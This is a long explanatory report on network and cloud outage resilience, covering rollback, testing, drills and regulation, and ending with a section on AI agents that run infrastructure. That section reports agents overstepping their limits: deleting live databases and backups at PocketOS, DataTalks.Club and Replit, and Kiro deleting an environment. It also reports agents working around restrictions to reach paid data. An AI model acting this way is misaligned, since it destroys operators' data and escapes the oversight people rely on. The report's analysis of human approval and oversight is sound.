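Engineers who manage routers only over the network that carries customer traffic can lock themselves out with one bad change. Someone must then travel to the router, and if many sites fail at once, restoring them all could take days, according to the 2024 edition of Ofcom's *Network and service resilience guidance for communication providers*.

Out-of-band access lets engineers reach a router during an outage without travelling to the site. Typically, a small computer beside the router plugs into its console port, which usually works even when the router can't forward traffic. The computer has its own connection, perhaps through another company's mobile network, so an engineer in the NOC can log in and type commands to the router. According to Xona Partners, the management network that Rogers built after its 2022 outage uses other companies' links to reach the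 consoles at some locations.

In 2020, T-Mobile's engineers knew which link to turn back on but needed an hour to reach it, so a working backup connection would have saved most of that hour. The benefit at Rogers is harder to estimate because engineers would have had the error logs much sooner but would still have had to work out that the distribution routers were flooding the core.

A backup link can also fail along with the main one. The two may share a cable duct or a power supply, or the router may check passwords with a server reachable only over the main network. The surest way to find such a dependency is to switch off the main path and try to log in over the backup. Xona Partners took the missing backup links at Rogers as a sign that the company had not thoroughly practised its disaster recovery plan.

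Staff phones also need to work when the operator's own network fails. Rogers had only a limited number of SIM cards from rival networks when its network went down, and a card kept at head office doesn't help an engineer who is at home at 5 a.m. The CRTC (2025) lists a suggestion from a Canadian advisory committee of telecom companies and government that operators consider giving dual SIM cards to critical suppliers too. This would help bring a vendor's experts into the first call.

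### Undoing a change

If an operator makes six changes in one night and calls are failing by morning, engineers who can't tell which change is responsible will need an average of 3.5 attempts to roll back the right one. At 30 minutes per attempt, that takes 1 hour 45 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for a single change. Xona Partners concluded that the number of changes Rogers made in one maintenance window contributed to the wrong diagnosis.

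Large operators make too many changes to do them one at a time, but they can separate changes that might cause the same symptom. For instance, they can avoid altering route filters and routing software in the same region on the same night. This requires somebody to know which changes could produce similar faults.

A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad change by applying it to a few routers first, but it works poorly when the harm builds up with each router. Suppose a new setting makes every router send the core an extra 1,000 routes, and the core has room for 100,000 more. The operator changes four routers, then 40 more, and sees no trouble. When it changes the remaining 356, the core runs out of room at the 101st router overall. An engineer who had watched the core's memory as well as the state of the service could have predicted this after the first four.

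To stage updates, operators also need to control when equipment installs them. The Canadian committee recommends disabling "auto-apply" functions, which can install an update as soon as it arrives.

Timed rollback, which restores a router's old settings unless an engineer confirms the new ones, might work like this with a ten-minute timer.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The engineer enters a new filter. The router saves its old configuration, applies the new one and starts the timer. |
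| 2:01 | The engineer's screen freezes, because the filter also blocks the addresses from which engineers log in. |
| 2:02–2:09 | The engineer tries to log in again and can't. Some customers behind the router have lost service. |
| 2:10 | The router has received no confirmation, so it restores the old configuration. |
| 2:12 | The router has exchanged routes with its neighbours again, and service returns. The engineer logs in and finds the mistake. |

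Without the timer, customers would have waited for somebody to drive to the site.

Rogers had not set up this rollback timer on its core or distribution routers in 2022, and Xona Partners thought it unclear whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. The published times suggest that the timer's length would have mattered. Staff deleted the filter at 4:43 a.m., and the core routers were overloaded by 4:58. A ten-minute timer would have restored the filter at 4:53, perhaps soon enough to save part of the core, but a 20-minute timer would have restored it too late, at 5:03. Neither would have helped if an engineer had seen a healthy distribution router and confirmed the change.

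Operators can reduce that risk by requiring checks on other equipment, such as a count of the routes in the core and a test call, before anyone confirms a change. But if a script confirms each change as soon as the router responds, the timer protects against little more than a lost connection. Rollback also restores settings without repairing everything the change caused. AT&T reversed its faulty 2024 change in about two hours, then spent most of the day reconnecting phones.

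### Testing a change before it goes live

A laboratory test is useful only to the extent that the lab resembles the live network. Ofcom asks whether the operator has tested a change in a representative environment at full load, which can be measured by subscribers, routing table size or messages per second. It also wants tests to cover how the change would be reversed. Xona Partners consider reproducing the live network and simulating enough different faults the hardest parts of testing.

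Configuration-checking software needs no spare routers. It reads the proposed settings for every router, calculates which routes each would accept and pass on, and compares the result with rules that engineers have written. One rule might be that no distribution router may pass more than 5,000 routes from BGP into OSPF. The Rogers network would have met this rule until the deletion, which the software could have refused after calculating that it would let far more than 5,000 internet routes into OSPF. Xona Partners lists automated audits of such commands among the industry's established safeguards.

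The same method could have caught T-Mobile's wrong weights. The software would remove each link from its map in turn, recalculate the paths and report any that sent call signalling through a router that couldn't handle it. A network with 500 links needs 500 such calculations. Checking every pair of failed links takes 124,750 more, which is feasible for a computer but not by hand.

A checker can miss whatever its rules and data leave out. It wouldn't have found the error in T-Mobile's registration software, because that error wasn't in the configuration. It could have predicted the 2023 Optus failure only if it had included a manufacturer's default that Optus says its team didn't know about. If it relied on a faulty inventory like AT&T's, it could consistently approve a dangerous change.

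A digital twin goes further by simulating the network's behavior as well as its configuration. Outshift by Cisco, the equipment maker's unit for new technology, describes a trial with the Swiss operator Swisscom. A routine configuration change had passed Swisscom's standard laboratory tests but then disrupted service on the live network. The two companies recreated the change using a twin, AI agents and a map of network dependencies. The system flagged the misconfiguration behind the outage, and all the tests passed after the companies corrected it.

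This is the vendor's own account of one outage whose cause the companies already knew. It doesn't report how often the system misses a harmful change or flags a harmless one. An engineer would want to know both rates before trusting it, because people soon ignore a checker that flags every tenth change. Swisscom and Cisco are still exploring how to use parts of the system in operations. Even so, the trial is a useful example of a twin exposing a fault that laboratory testing had missed.

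A twin's prediction may also no longer apply if a cable fails after the simulation but before the change. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of automatic network control, distinguishes predicting what an action will do from deciding whether to allow it under current conditions. For that decision, the operator needs a last check against the live network, or a rule that cancels the change when something it depends on has altered.

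### Recording why a setting exists

A useful decision log records which function chose each setting and what goal the setting serves. With such a log, the engineer in the earlier example of the hospital and the factory could have found out why 20% of a cell's capacity was reserved.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | Reserved capacity 20%, previously 18% |
| Changed by | Radio controller, 3 March, 2:05 p.m. |
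| Goals | Hospital's limit on delay; factory's limit on delay |
| Evidence | Predicted delay above the limit at 18% once the factory connects |
| Review when | Either contract ends, or delay stays well below both limits for a month |

Operators seem most likely to leave out the last field. Optus shortened its emergency call timer to cope with a fault in one Google phone, and kept the short setting after Google had fixed the fault. A note to review the timer once the fault was fixed would have given somebody a reason to change it back. Belter and Głąbowski propose software that stores the assumptions behind each automatic decision, checks them continuously, and raises a warning when one stops being true. They offer this as a direction for research and have yet to test it in experiments.

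In its guidance, Ofcom asks for a related record, a map of which services depend on which equipment. Engineers can use it before a change to see what they might break, and during an outage to trace the failed service back to the equipment.

Records help only if engineers can get at them. Rogers's error logs were on routers that nobody could reach, so an operator should keep copies outside the network they describe. Engineers also need to be able to search the records by setting, place and time, because nobody will read 192,000 entries a day. An entry from an AI agent may give a reason that had little to do with the agent's choice, so engineers should trust the explanation less than the time, the old value and the new value, which are still reliable.

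### Limits on automatic controllers

Engineers can set limits in advance on a control loop that runs too fast for them to approve each decision. Belter and Głąbowski trace one method to the Simplex architecture, a design for safety-critical systems in which a simple controller takes over if a more advanced one behaves unsafely.

A separate, simple program could stop an energy-saving function that manages 200 cells from switching off more than 20 at a time. If the call failure rate stayed above 2% for five minutes, the program would switch every cell back on and lock the function until an engineer released it. An engineer could read the whole program in a few minutes and predict the worst the energy-saving function could do, even if the function is too complicated for anyone to predict exactly how it will behave.

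It is hard to choose limits for functions that share a network. An energy-saving function might be allowed to switch off 10% of an area's capacity, and reservations for special customers might take up to 20% of what is left. If both use their full allowance, ordinary customers are left with 72%. On an evening when they need 75%, calls will fail even though each function has obeyed its limit. Belter and Głąbowski point out that existing rules for conflicts between radio applications may also act only after performance has dropped, by rolling a setting back.

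A safety limit can itself cause an outage, as one did at Optus in 2023. It can also hide a fault in a controller if the safety program keeps correcting the controller's errors. The program should therefore raise an alarm each time it intervenes, and the operator should test what happens when every copy of the program acts at once.

### Keeping skills in use

Rogers held drills before its 2022 outage, and its business continuity team had annual training. The drills didn't expose the shortage of SIM cards from rival carriers or the lack of a backup connection to the NOC. After the outage, the company ran tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, and Xona Partners advised it to go beyond them. Only a practical drill will reveal that staff can't log in to a router, because in a tabletop exercise they can simply say that they would.

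In a drill, one engineer could plant a fault in a laboratory network and switch off part of the monitoring. A team that doesn't know what the fault is would then find and fix it, while someone records how long the team takes to gain access to the equipment, identify the cause and restore service. Recording these times separately would show whether the team needs better links to the equipment, better data or more practice.

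Engineers can also lack the skills to run new equipment. Ofcom reports a number of significant outages in network functions that operators had moved onto cloud software. In its general assessment, these tended to result from immature and complex products combined with skills gaps among technical and operational staff. Those engineers may never have learned the new systems, in which case they need training before launch, because refresher drills would come too late.

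An operator could preserve older skills by assigning some routine faults to engineers instead of software. If a NOC has 40 engineers and its software resolves 9,500 of 10,000 tickets a month, giving people 2% of those 9,500 would add almost five tickets per engineer each month. The operator should choose faults that customers can tolerate for an extra half hour. The practice keeps engineers used to reading logs and testing explanations, though it won't prepare them for a national routing failure.

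Open-loop periods give engineers practice with a new system before it runs alone. They learn more if they write down what they would do before seeing the software's proposal, since approving a list takes little thought. The operator can then measure both how often the software was right and how often the engineers could predict what it would propose. Most operators that describe how they close a loop mention only how often the software was right.

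After 300 correct changes in a row, an operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, if future conditions resemble those of the trial. But at 3,000 changes a day, an error rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 30 bad changes. An operator would want a longer trial, or a dependable way to undo mistakes, before letting the system make these changes without human approval.

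How often engineers need to practise is uncertain. Ofcom's guidance calls for "periodic exercises and testing" and Xona Partners recommend regular drills, but neither sets an interval based on how quickly skills fade. The decline among the Polish endoscopists appeared within three months, but their work differs too much from network engineering to show whether an annual drill is too rare. An operator could work out its own interval by giving similar faults to engineers who last practised three, six and twelve months ago.

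### What regulators require in 2026

Canada's firmest general rules cover what operators do after an outage begins. The CRTC (2025) requires operators to notify it and other authorities of major outages and later file a detailed report. Most of the requirements took effect in November 2025, according to Cartt.ca. The CRTC has also ordered measures to protect emergency calls and public alerts.

Most of the practices described above are still recommendations in Canada. In its September 2025 consultation, the CRTC lists separate management networks, SIM cards from rival carriers, laboratory tests, automatic rollback, drills and a skilled workforce, and asks which should become mandatory. It also asks whether operators should have to keep a record of network changes. The consultation was still receiving replies in late August 2026.

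British law sets a general duty and leaves much of the method to operators. They must take "appropriate and proportionate steps" to identify and reduce risks and to prepare for failures, according to the UK government's *Communication providers ensuring telecom services are resilient*. One regulation requires them to ensure that the people responsible for this work are competent and have the resources they need. Ofcom publishes guidance on what it expects in practice. In the 2024 edition, it expected operators to consider whether out-of-band management was appropriate, but did not require them to use it. Ofcom issued an updated edition in June 2026 that clarifies what mobile operators should do about power cuts, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The updated guidance covers network availability and performance but not cybersecurity, which has a separate code, according to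 Comms Council UK's *Ofcom publishes updated resilience guidance for telecoms providers* (2026).

In the US, a 2022 FCC order requires operators to notify emergency call centres by phone and email within 30 minutes of discovering an outage that might affect the centres. Operators must also report major outages to the FCC. The FCC's 2019 reminder to the industry about separate management connections was only advice. Australia requires operators to give callers access to the emergency number, and its regulator has taken Optus to court over this duty. Operators there must also check on people whose emergency calls failed. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires telecom operators to manage risks to their networks, with measures that include business continuity and cybersecurity training, but leaves much of the detail to member states.

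The consultancy Gartner compared rules in all these places for the Canadian authorities. According to the Canadian Telecommunications Association's *Reply CRTC 2025-226* (2026), Gartner found that regulators generally take a light-touch approach to technical and operational practices and let the industry work out what is best. The association represents operators and opposes new mandates, so it had reason to quote that finding.

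The association argues that outages alone don't prove that regulation has failed. Before a practice becomes mandatory, it wants evidence that there is a defined problem and that the rule would materially reduce it at a reasonable cost. When British Columbia proposed annual stress tests, audits and quarterly reports, the association replied that the province had not shown that they would improve results. It also quotes the operator Eastlink, which said that a measure suited to rural Newfoundland may make no sense in downtown Vancouver.

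That is a good argument against prescribing one network design for everyone, but a weaker one against requiring some independent way to reach core equipment. Market incentives didn't lead Rogers to build one before 2022, and T-Mobile had not provided one for the affected router eight months after the FCC's reminder. Operators also hold most of the evidence that the association asks for. REMI Network's *Telecom system outages tied to new protocols* reports that the CRTC "encourages" them to share lessons that it can publish, but the CRTC doesn't require it. The mandatory reports should at least give the regulator a better record of causes and repair times.

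### Whether more automation would be the better remedy

People deleted the filter at Rogers, skipped the review at AT&T, entered the wrong weights at T-Mobile and locked an Optus gateway without diverting its calls. An operator might reasonably conclude that it should spend money on automating these tasks instead of training people to do them. Software could have prevented the gateway from being locked until its calls had been diverted. Ofcom accepts that automation makes configuration repeatable and lets operators test the outcome beforehand. It considers automation essential in cloud-based networks, which are too large and changeable to run in the old way.

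Ofcom also warns that automation could fail catastrophically if its software or logic is wrong, and that engineers need to be able to explain why an AI system failed in order to prevent it from happening again. How much practice engineers lose depends on what the operator automates. Software that blocks a dangerous command prevents slips and takes away little practice, because the engineer still plans the change and diagnoses the result. Software that plans, makes and repairs changes by itself may prevent more slips, but engineers then get less practice.

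In a hypothetical example, an operator has ten two-hour outages a year from human slips, or 20 hours in total. If automation prevents eight of them, total downtime still falls unless the remaining two average more than ten hours each, five times as long as before. Loss of skill would have to be severe to cancel the benefit, though the remaining faults would probably be the harder ones, and this calculation leaves out any new outages that the automation causes.

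An operator can gain from automation and still have enough staff time to keep its engineers in practice. In the NOC with 40 engineers, a four-hour drill every three months for each group of five would take 640 hours of staff time a year. The tickets held back for manual work, at half an hour each, would take another 1,140 hours. The total is roughly one engineer's working year, or 2.5% of staff time, excluding the time spent preparing the drills.

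In most years the operator would gain little from the time spent on drills. But shortening an outage like Rogers's by one hour would prevent 12 million user-hours of lost service (customers affected multiplied by hours lost). That is 150 times the 80,000 user-hours that Ofcom treats as significant for a fixed network. A small operator with six engineers faces a harder choice, because it can't spare a whole team for a drill and has far fewer customers to share the cost. It may do better to pay for a vendor's experts and a reliable backup link, and to practise little more than how to use them.

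## What carries over to AI agents that run infrastructure

Telecom operators often need a vendor to explain how their equipment works. Large cloud and internet companies, which run their own data centres, need this much less. At these companies, "the same teams that build the software often operate it", as Viavi's Kangru told Fierce Network, while telecom operators have to add automation to purchased systems whose makers never planned for it. If a lack of inside knowledge is what slows diagnosis, the cloud and internet companies should find their faults quickly. Google, Facebook and Amazon have each published an account of an outage in which automation played a large part, though none of the accounts mentions an AI agent.

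### Three outages at companies that wrote their own software

On 2 June 2019, Google's maintenance software began a rare type of maintenance at one location. During such work, it stops the programs on the affected machines or moves them elsewhere. Two normally harmless settings let it stop the programs that control Google's network, and a bug let it do so in several locations at once. The network ran without those programs for a few minutes, then withdrew BGP routes between the affected locations, and the remaining links became congested (Google Cloud, 2019).

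Engineers received an alert two minutes after the failure began, but their diagnostic tools had to share the congested network. They took 76 minutes to find the cause and halt the maintenance software. Restoring full service took another three hours and nine minutes, partly because the control programs had lost their configuration data and engineers had to rebuild it.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance, when a command meant to assess spare capacity disconnected the company's data centres from one another. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. According to Facebook (2021), an automatic rule then made the outage worse. The company's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, stop advertising themselves over BGP when they can't reach a data centre. This rule is sensible when a single site is faulty, but every site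 lost contact at once, so they all withdrew, much as the Optus routers did two years later.

Engineers lost the main network, out-of-band access and many of their internal tools at the same time. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but security measures slowed their entry and their access to the equipment, which delayed confirmation of the problem. Restarting was also risky, because power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems. Engineers raised the load gradually, using what they had learned from drills in which the company took whole regions offline.

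The Amazon outage of October 2025 is closer to a failure of automation alone. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a hidden defect and mentions no change made by a person. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses a program called the Planner to write new versions of the DNS record for its DynamoDB database service. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that the system survives if one copy fails. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

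1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use, then gets delayed.
2. Enactor B applies plan 140 and starts deleting plans that are much older.
3. Enactor A, relying on its earlier check, finally applies plan 100 over plan 140.
4. Enactor B deletes plan 100 as obsolete, which removes every address from the record.

The programs could not repair the empty record, so engineers corrected it by hand. They identified DNS as the source after 50 minutes and restored it less than two hours later. By then the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to re-register them all, but there were so many that attempts expired before it could finish, and it had to queue them again. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they throttled incoming work and restarted selected machines,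 109 minutes after the DNS repair.

Later that morning, automatic health checks began removing working equipment from service because its network settings hadn't arrived yet. Engineers switched off the automatic response at 9:36 a.m. and turned it back on in the afternoon.

### Whether writing the software made diagnosis faster

| | Google, 2019 | Facebook, 2021 | Amazon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
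| Start of outage to cause | 76 minutes | Not in Facebook's account | 50 minutes |
| Start of outage to full recovery | 4 hours 25 minutes | Not in Facebook's account | About 14 and a half hours |
| Main obstacle for engineers | Tools shared the congested network | No remote access | No procedure for part of the recovery |

Google and Amazon found the cause far sooner than Rogers, which needed about 14 hours, or CenturyLink, which needed about 17. That fits Kangru's argument but is weak evidence for it, because it rests on two figures that the companies reported themselves. Amazon's 50 minutes also covers only identifying the broken DNS record, and its engineers may have needed longer to work out how the Enactors had emptied it. AT&T, a telecom operator like Rogers and CenturyLink, took only about two hours to reverse its faulty change in 2024.

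Facebook's engineers also had inside knowledge, but they could not confirm the problem until colleagues had got into the buildings. In that case, access seems to have mattered more than who had written the software. Amazon's engineers, despite their inside knowledge, did not know what the server-management software would do when a very large number of servers came back at the same time. A company can write all the software it runs and still not know how the programs will behave together.

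The benefit of a company writing its own software is clearer after an outage. Google decided to make its control programs store their configuration, which it expected to shorten recovery tenfold. AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect. By contrast, CenturyLink and its supplier still couldn't explain their faulty card eight months later. This advantage depends on having engineers who know the code, so a cloud company could lose some of it if AI agents wrote most of its software.

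### AI agents that changed live infrastructure

No published investigation appears to blame an AI agent for a major telecom outage. In most of the documented cases from 2025 and 2026, a small company had given a coding agent, which writes and runs software, access to its live systems.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on, according to a Financial Times report described in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The AWS outage reportedly lasted 13 hours (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*), though Amazon calls it brief and blames "misconfigured access controls". It affected only one region's Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. The Decoder reports that Amazon told the Financial Times the engineer involved had "broader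 permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Kiro's permissions explain why it was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. The same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, as Amazon argues, but a person with those permissions might have looked for a less drastic fix. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To find out whether they are, it would need error rates for people and agents doing the same work.

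In April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that handles reservations for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor that uses AI to write its summaries. The company's founder told reporters that the agent had been working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. Techzine reports that the agent then used an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad permissions. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that the cloud provider helped resolve the incident.

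A month earlier, the developer Alexey Grigorev had described how Claude Code deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course site. The agent had created duplicate resources by mistake and was trying to remove them. AWS restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) lists the missing safeguards, including manual review and a check that the backups worked.

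In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes. The entrepreneur testing it, Jason Lemkin, lost records on more than 1,200 executives, Fortune (2025) reported. Unlike a lock on a radio setting, the freeze was evidently not enforced.

These four cases show that agents have damaged live systems, but not how often, because nobody has published the number of similar tasks that agents completed safely. All four also involve deletions, which people notice quickly. If an agent set a routing weight wrongly, the error might cause no trouble until a link failed, as at T-Mobile, and by then investigators might not trace it to the agent.

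Large outages in 2026 often had more ordinary causes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) includes outages caused by a damaged power cable, drone strikes on data centres and overheating. AI may also cause outages indirectly. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) links several November outages to companies rushing to patch security flaws that AI agents had found. A telecom operator rushing to patch such flaws would have to make more changes at once, with less time to test them.

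### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

AI agents, like older automation, can do damage before anyone can object, within minutes at Google and within seconds at PocketOS. Both can reach a lot of equipment, so one mistake can spread widely. Engineers take over from both only occasionally, often at night and without having followed what happened before.

A fault can also take away the tools an agent needs to investigate it. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that an Amazon team uses to diagnose alarms in the service that connects Kiro's users to AI models. The agent runs on a version of Kiro that normally sends its requests through that service. A complete failure of the service would therefore disable the agent too, unless the team has given it another route.

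The comparison is weaker for prediction. A handover-tuning function always has the same objective and can change only certain settings, within a range the operator has chosen. An agent given an instruction as broad as "restore service" decides for itself how to carry it out. Belter and Głąbowski draw a similar contrast between automation based on explicit rules and systems that decide from learned representations. Kangru said that testers used to write a test plan from a specification, but that an autonomous system often has no single correct outcome to test against.

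Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that more capable agents will be harder to predict. People are also complicated, but colleagues learn what to expect of one another. It would seem unreasonable for a colleague to exploit unknown security flaws to get a job done, yet OpenAI has described agents doing roughly that. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around restrictions, for instance to reach data that required a fee.

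Agents can explain themselves in words, which no SON function can do. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given". This apparent confession may not be a faithful account of what led the agent to act. The agent's command log is better evidence of what it did.

Agents are also harder to repair. AWS could find the race condition between its Enactors in the code, fix it and test the fix. If an agent deletes a database, its operator has no equivalent line of code to fix. The operator can change the agent's instructions or retrain the model, but can't be sure that either will prevent another deletion. Removing the agent's permission to delete is more reliable, and Amazon's response to the Kiro incident also focused on access.

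### What EU law asks of human overseers

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide systems classed as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These abilities overlap a good deal with operator comprehension.

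*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds no settled standard for when oversight is "effective", or for when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough, so it is unclear how anyone would check for that understanding. Awareness of automation bias may not help much, because it wouldn't give engineers the time to review thousands of proposals a day. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the conditions of its use cause the bias.

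Article 14 probably doesn't cover most network agents. Telecom networks count as digital infrastructure, since the EU directive from which the Act takes the term lists providers of public networks. But AI used in critical digital infrastructure is high-risk, and so covered by Article 14, only if it is a "safety component". Draft guidelines from May 2026 make this "a narrow gateway" with several conditions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The European Commission's example of a safety component is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

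By that reasoning, an agent that managed fire alarms at a telephone exchange would probably be high-risk, but one that tuned cells or repaired routers probably would not, even though its mistakes could stop emergency calls. The guidelines are still a draft and the European Commission may update its examples, so an operator whose agent handles emergency traffic can't yet be certain whether it is high-risk.

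The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for this category to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Rules for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

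### The dispute over human approval

Operators therefore have to decide mostly for themselves when a person should approve an agent's change. People who favour approval argue that it keeps somebody responsible and gives that person a chance to stop a mistake. Critics reply that approval becomes a formality when the approver can't judge the change.

Somarouthu's team gives one of the better examples of approval in practice. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm reported that AI models were stalling mid-answer. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had written a diagnosis that ruled out competing explanations and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read it and made the decision. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, so the team can require approval for the rest without slowing most of the investigation. But Somarouthu works on the product being described, and one successful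 case doesn't show whether the engineer would have caught a wrong diagnosis.

There is also a technical reason to keep a person involved. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) considers models superhuman at searching logs but finds that they still struggle to tell causes from correlations. An engineer who knows that two systems share a power supply might reject a diagnosis that blames one system for the other's failure.

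On the other side, the software developer Boris Tane argues that agents should be the first to respond to alarms. They would fix what they can and call a person only for new problems, after collecting the evidence. Hochstein, who summarises the proposal, expects this to work in many cases. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that practice is already moving that way, with agents helping small teams find causes and patch systems faster.

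Critics of approval can also point to people who approved bad changes. Three Nokia reviewers overlooked the missing diversion before the 2025 Optus outage, and an audit at Rogers missed the danger of deleting the filter. Those reviewers were checking plans made by other people. An agent's plan could be harder to review if the agent's reasoning is unfamiliar, or easier if its explanation is clear. Neither side has a field study counting how many harmful changes approvers stop.

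How operators use their reviewers' time probably matters a great deal. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, and engineers have 1,000 minutes to review them. If they spend a minute on each change and catch a fifth of the harmful ones, they stop four. Suppose instead that software picks out the 50 changes it rates riskiest, and engineers spend 20 minutes on each and catch four-fifths of the harmful ones in that group. If the group contains 15 of the 20 harmful changes, they stop 12. If it contains fewer than five, they stop fewer than they would have by reviewing every change for a minute. A misleading risk rating, like the one at Rogers, could cause this.

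Having an engineer approve an agent's changes doesn't ensure that blame is assigned fairly. Amazon described the Kiro incident as "user error", although the Financial Times reported that the agent chose the deletion. An engineer who approves changes without the time or data to judge them could similarly be blamed for an agent's actions. The company could instead hold responsible whoever granted the agent's permissions, since that person had time to consider the worst the agent could do with them.

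The case for requiring approval is strongest when an action can't be undone. A stop button would have been useless at PocketOS, because nobody could have noticed the problem and pressed it within nine seconds. A request to delete a live database is also fairly easy to judge, even for an engineer who can't repeat the agent's diagnosis. But the request would have to identify the database correctly, because an approver who believed it belonged to the test environment might have agreed.

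Even reversible repairs, which seem safer to leave to an agent, can accumulate. Hochstein mainly worries that an agent could meet a problem too complex for it and make the fault worse by trying to repair it. Engineers would then join late and have to understand both the fault and the agent, perhaps while the agent kept changing things. After six failed repairs, each of which they could keep or undo, they would face 64 possible combinations of settings. An operator could reduce this to four combinations by limiting the agent to two attempts before it has to stop and call someone.
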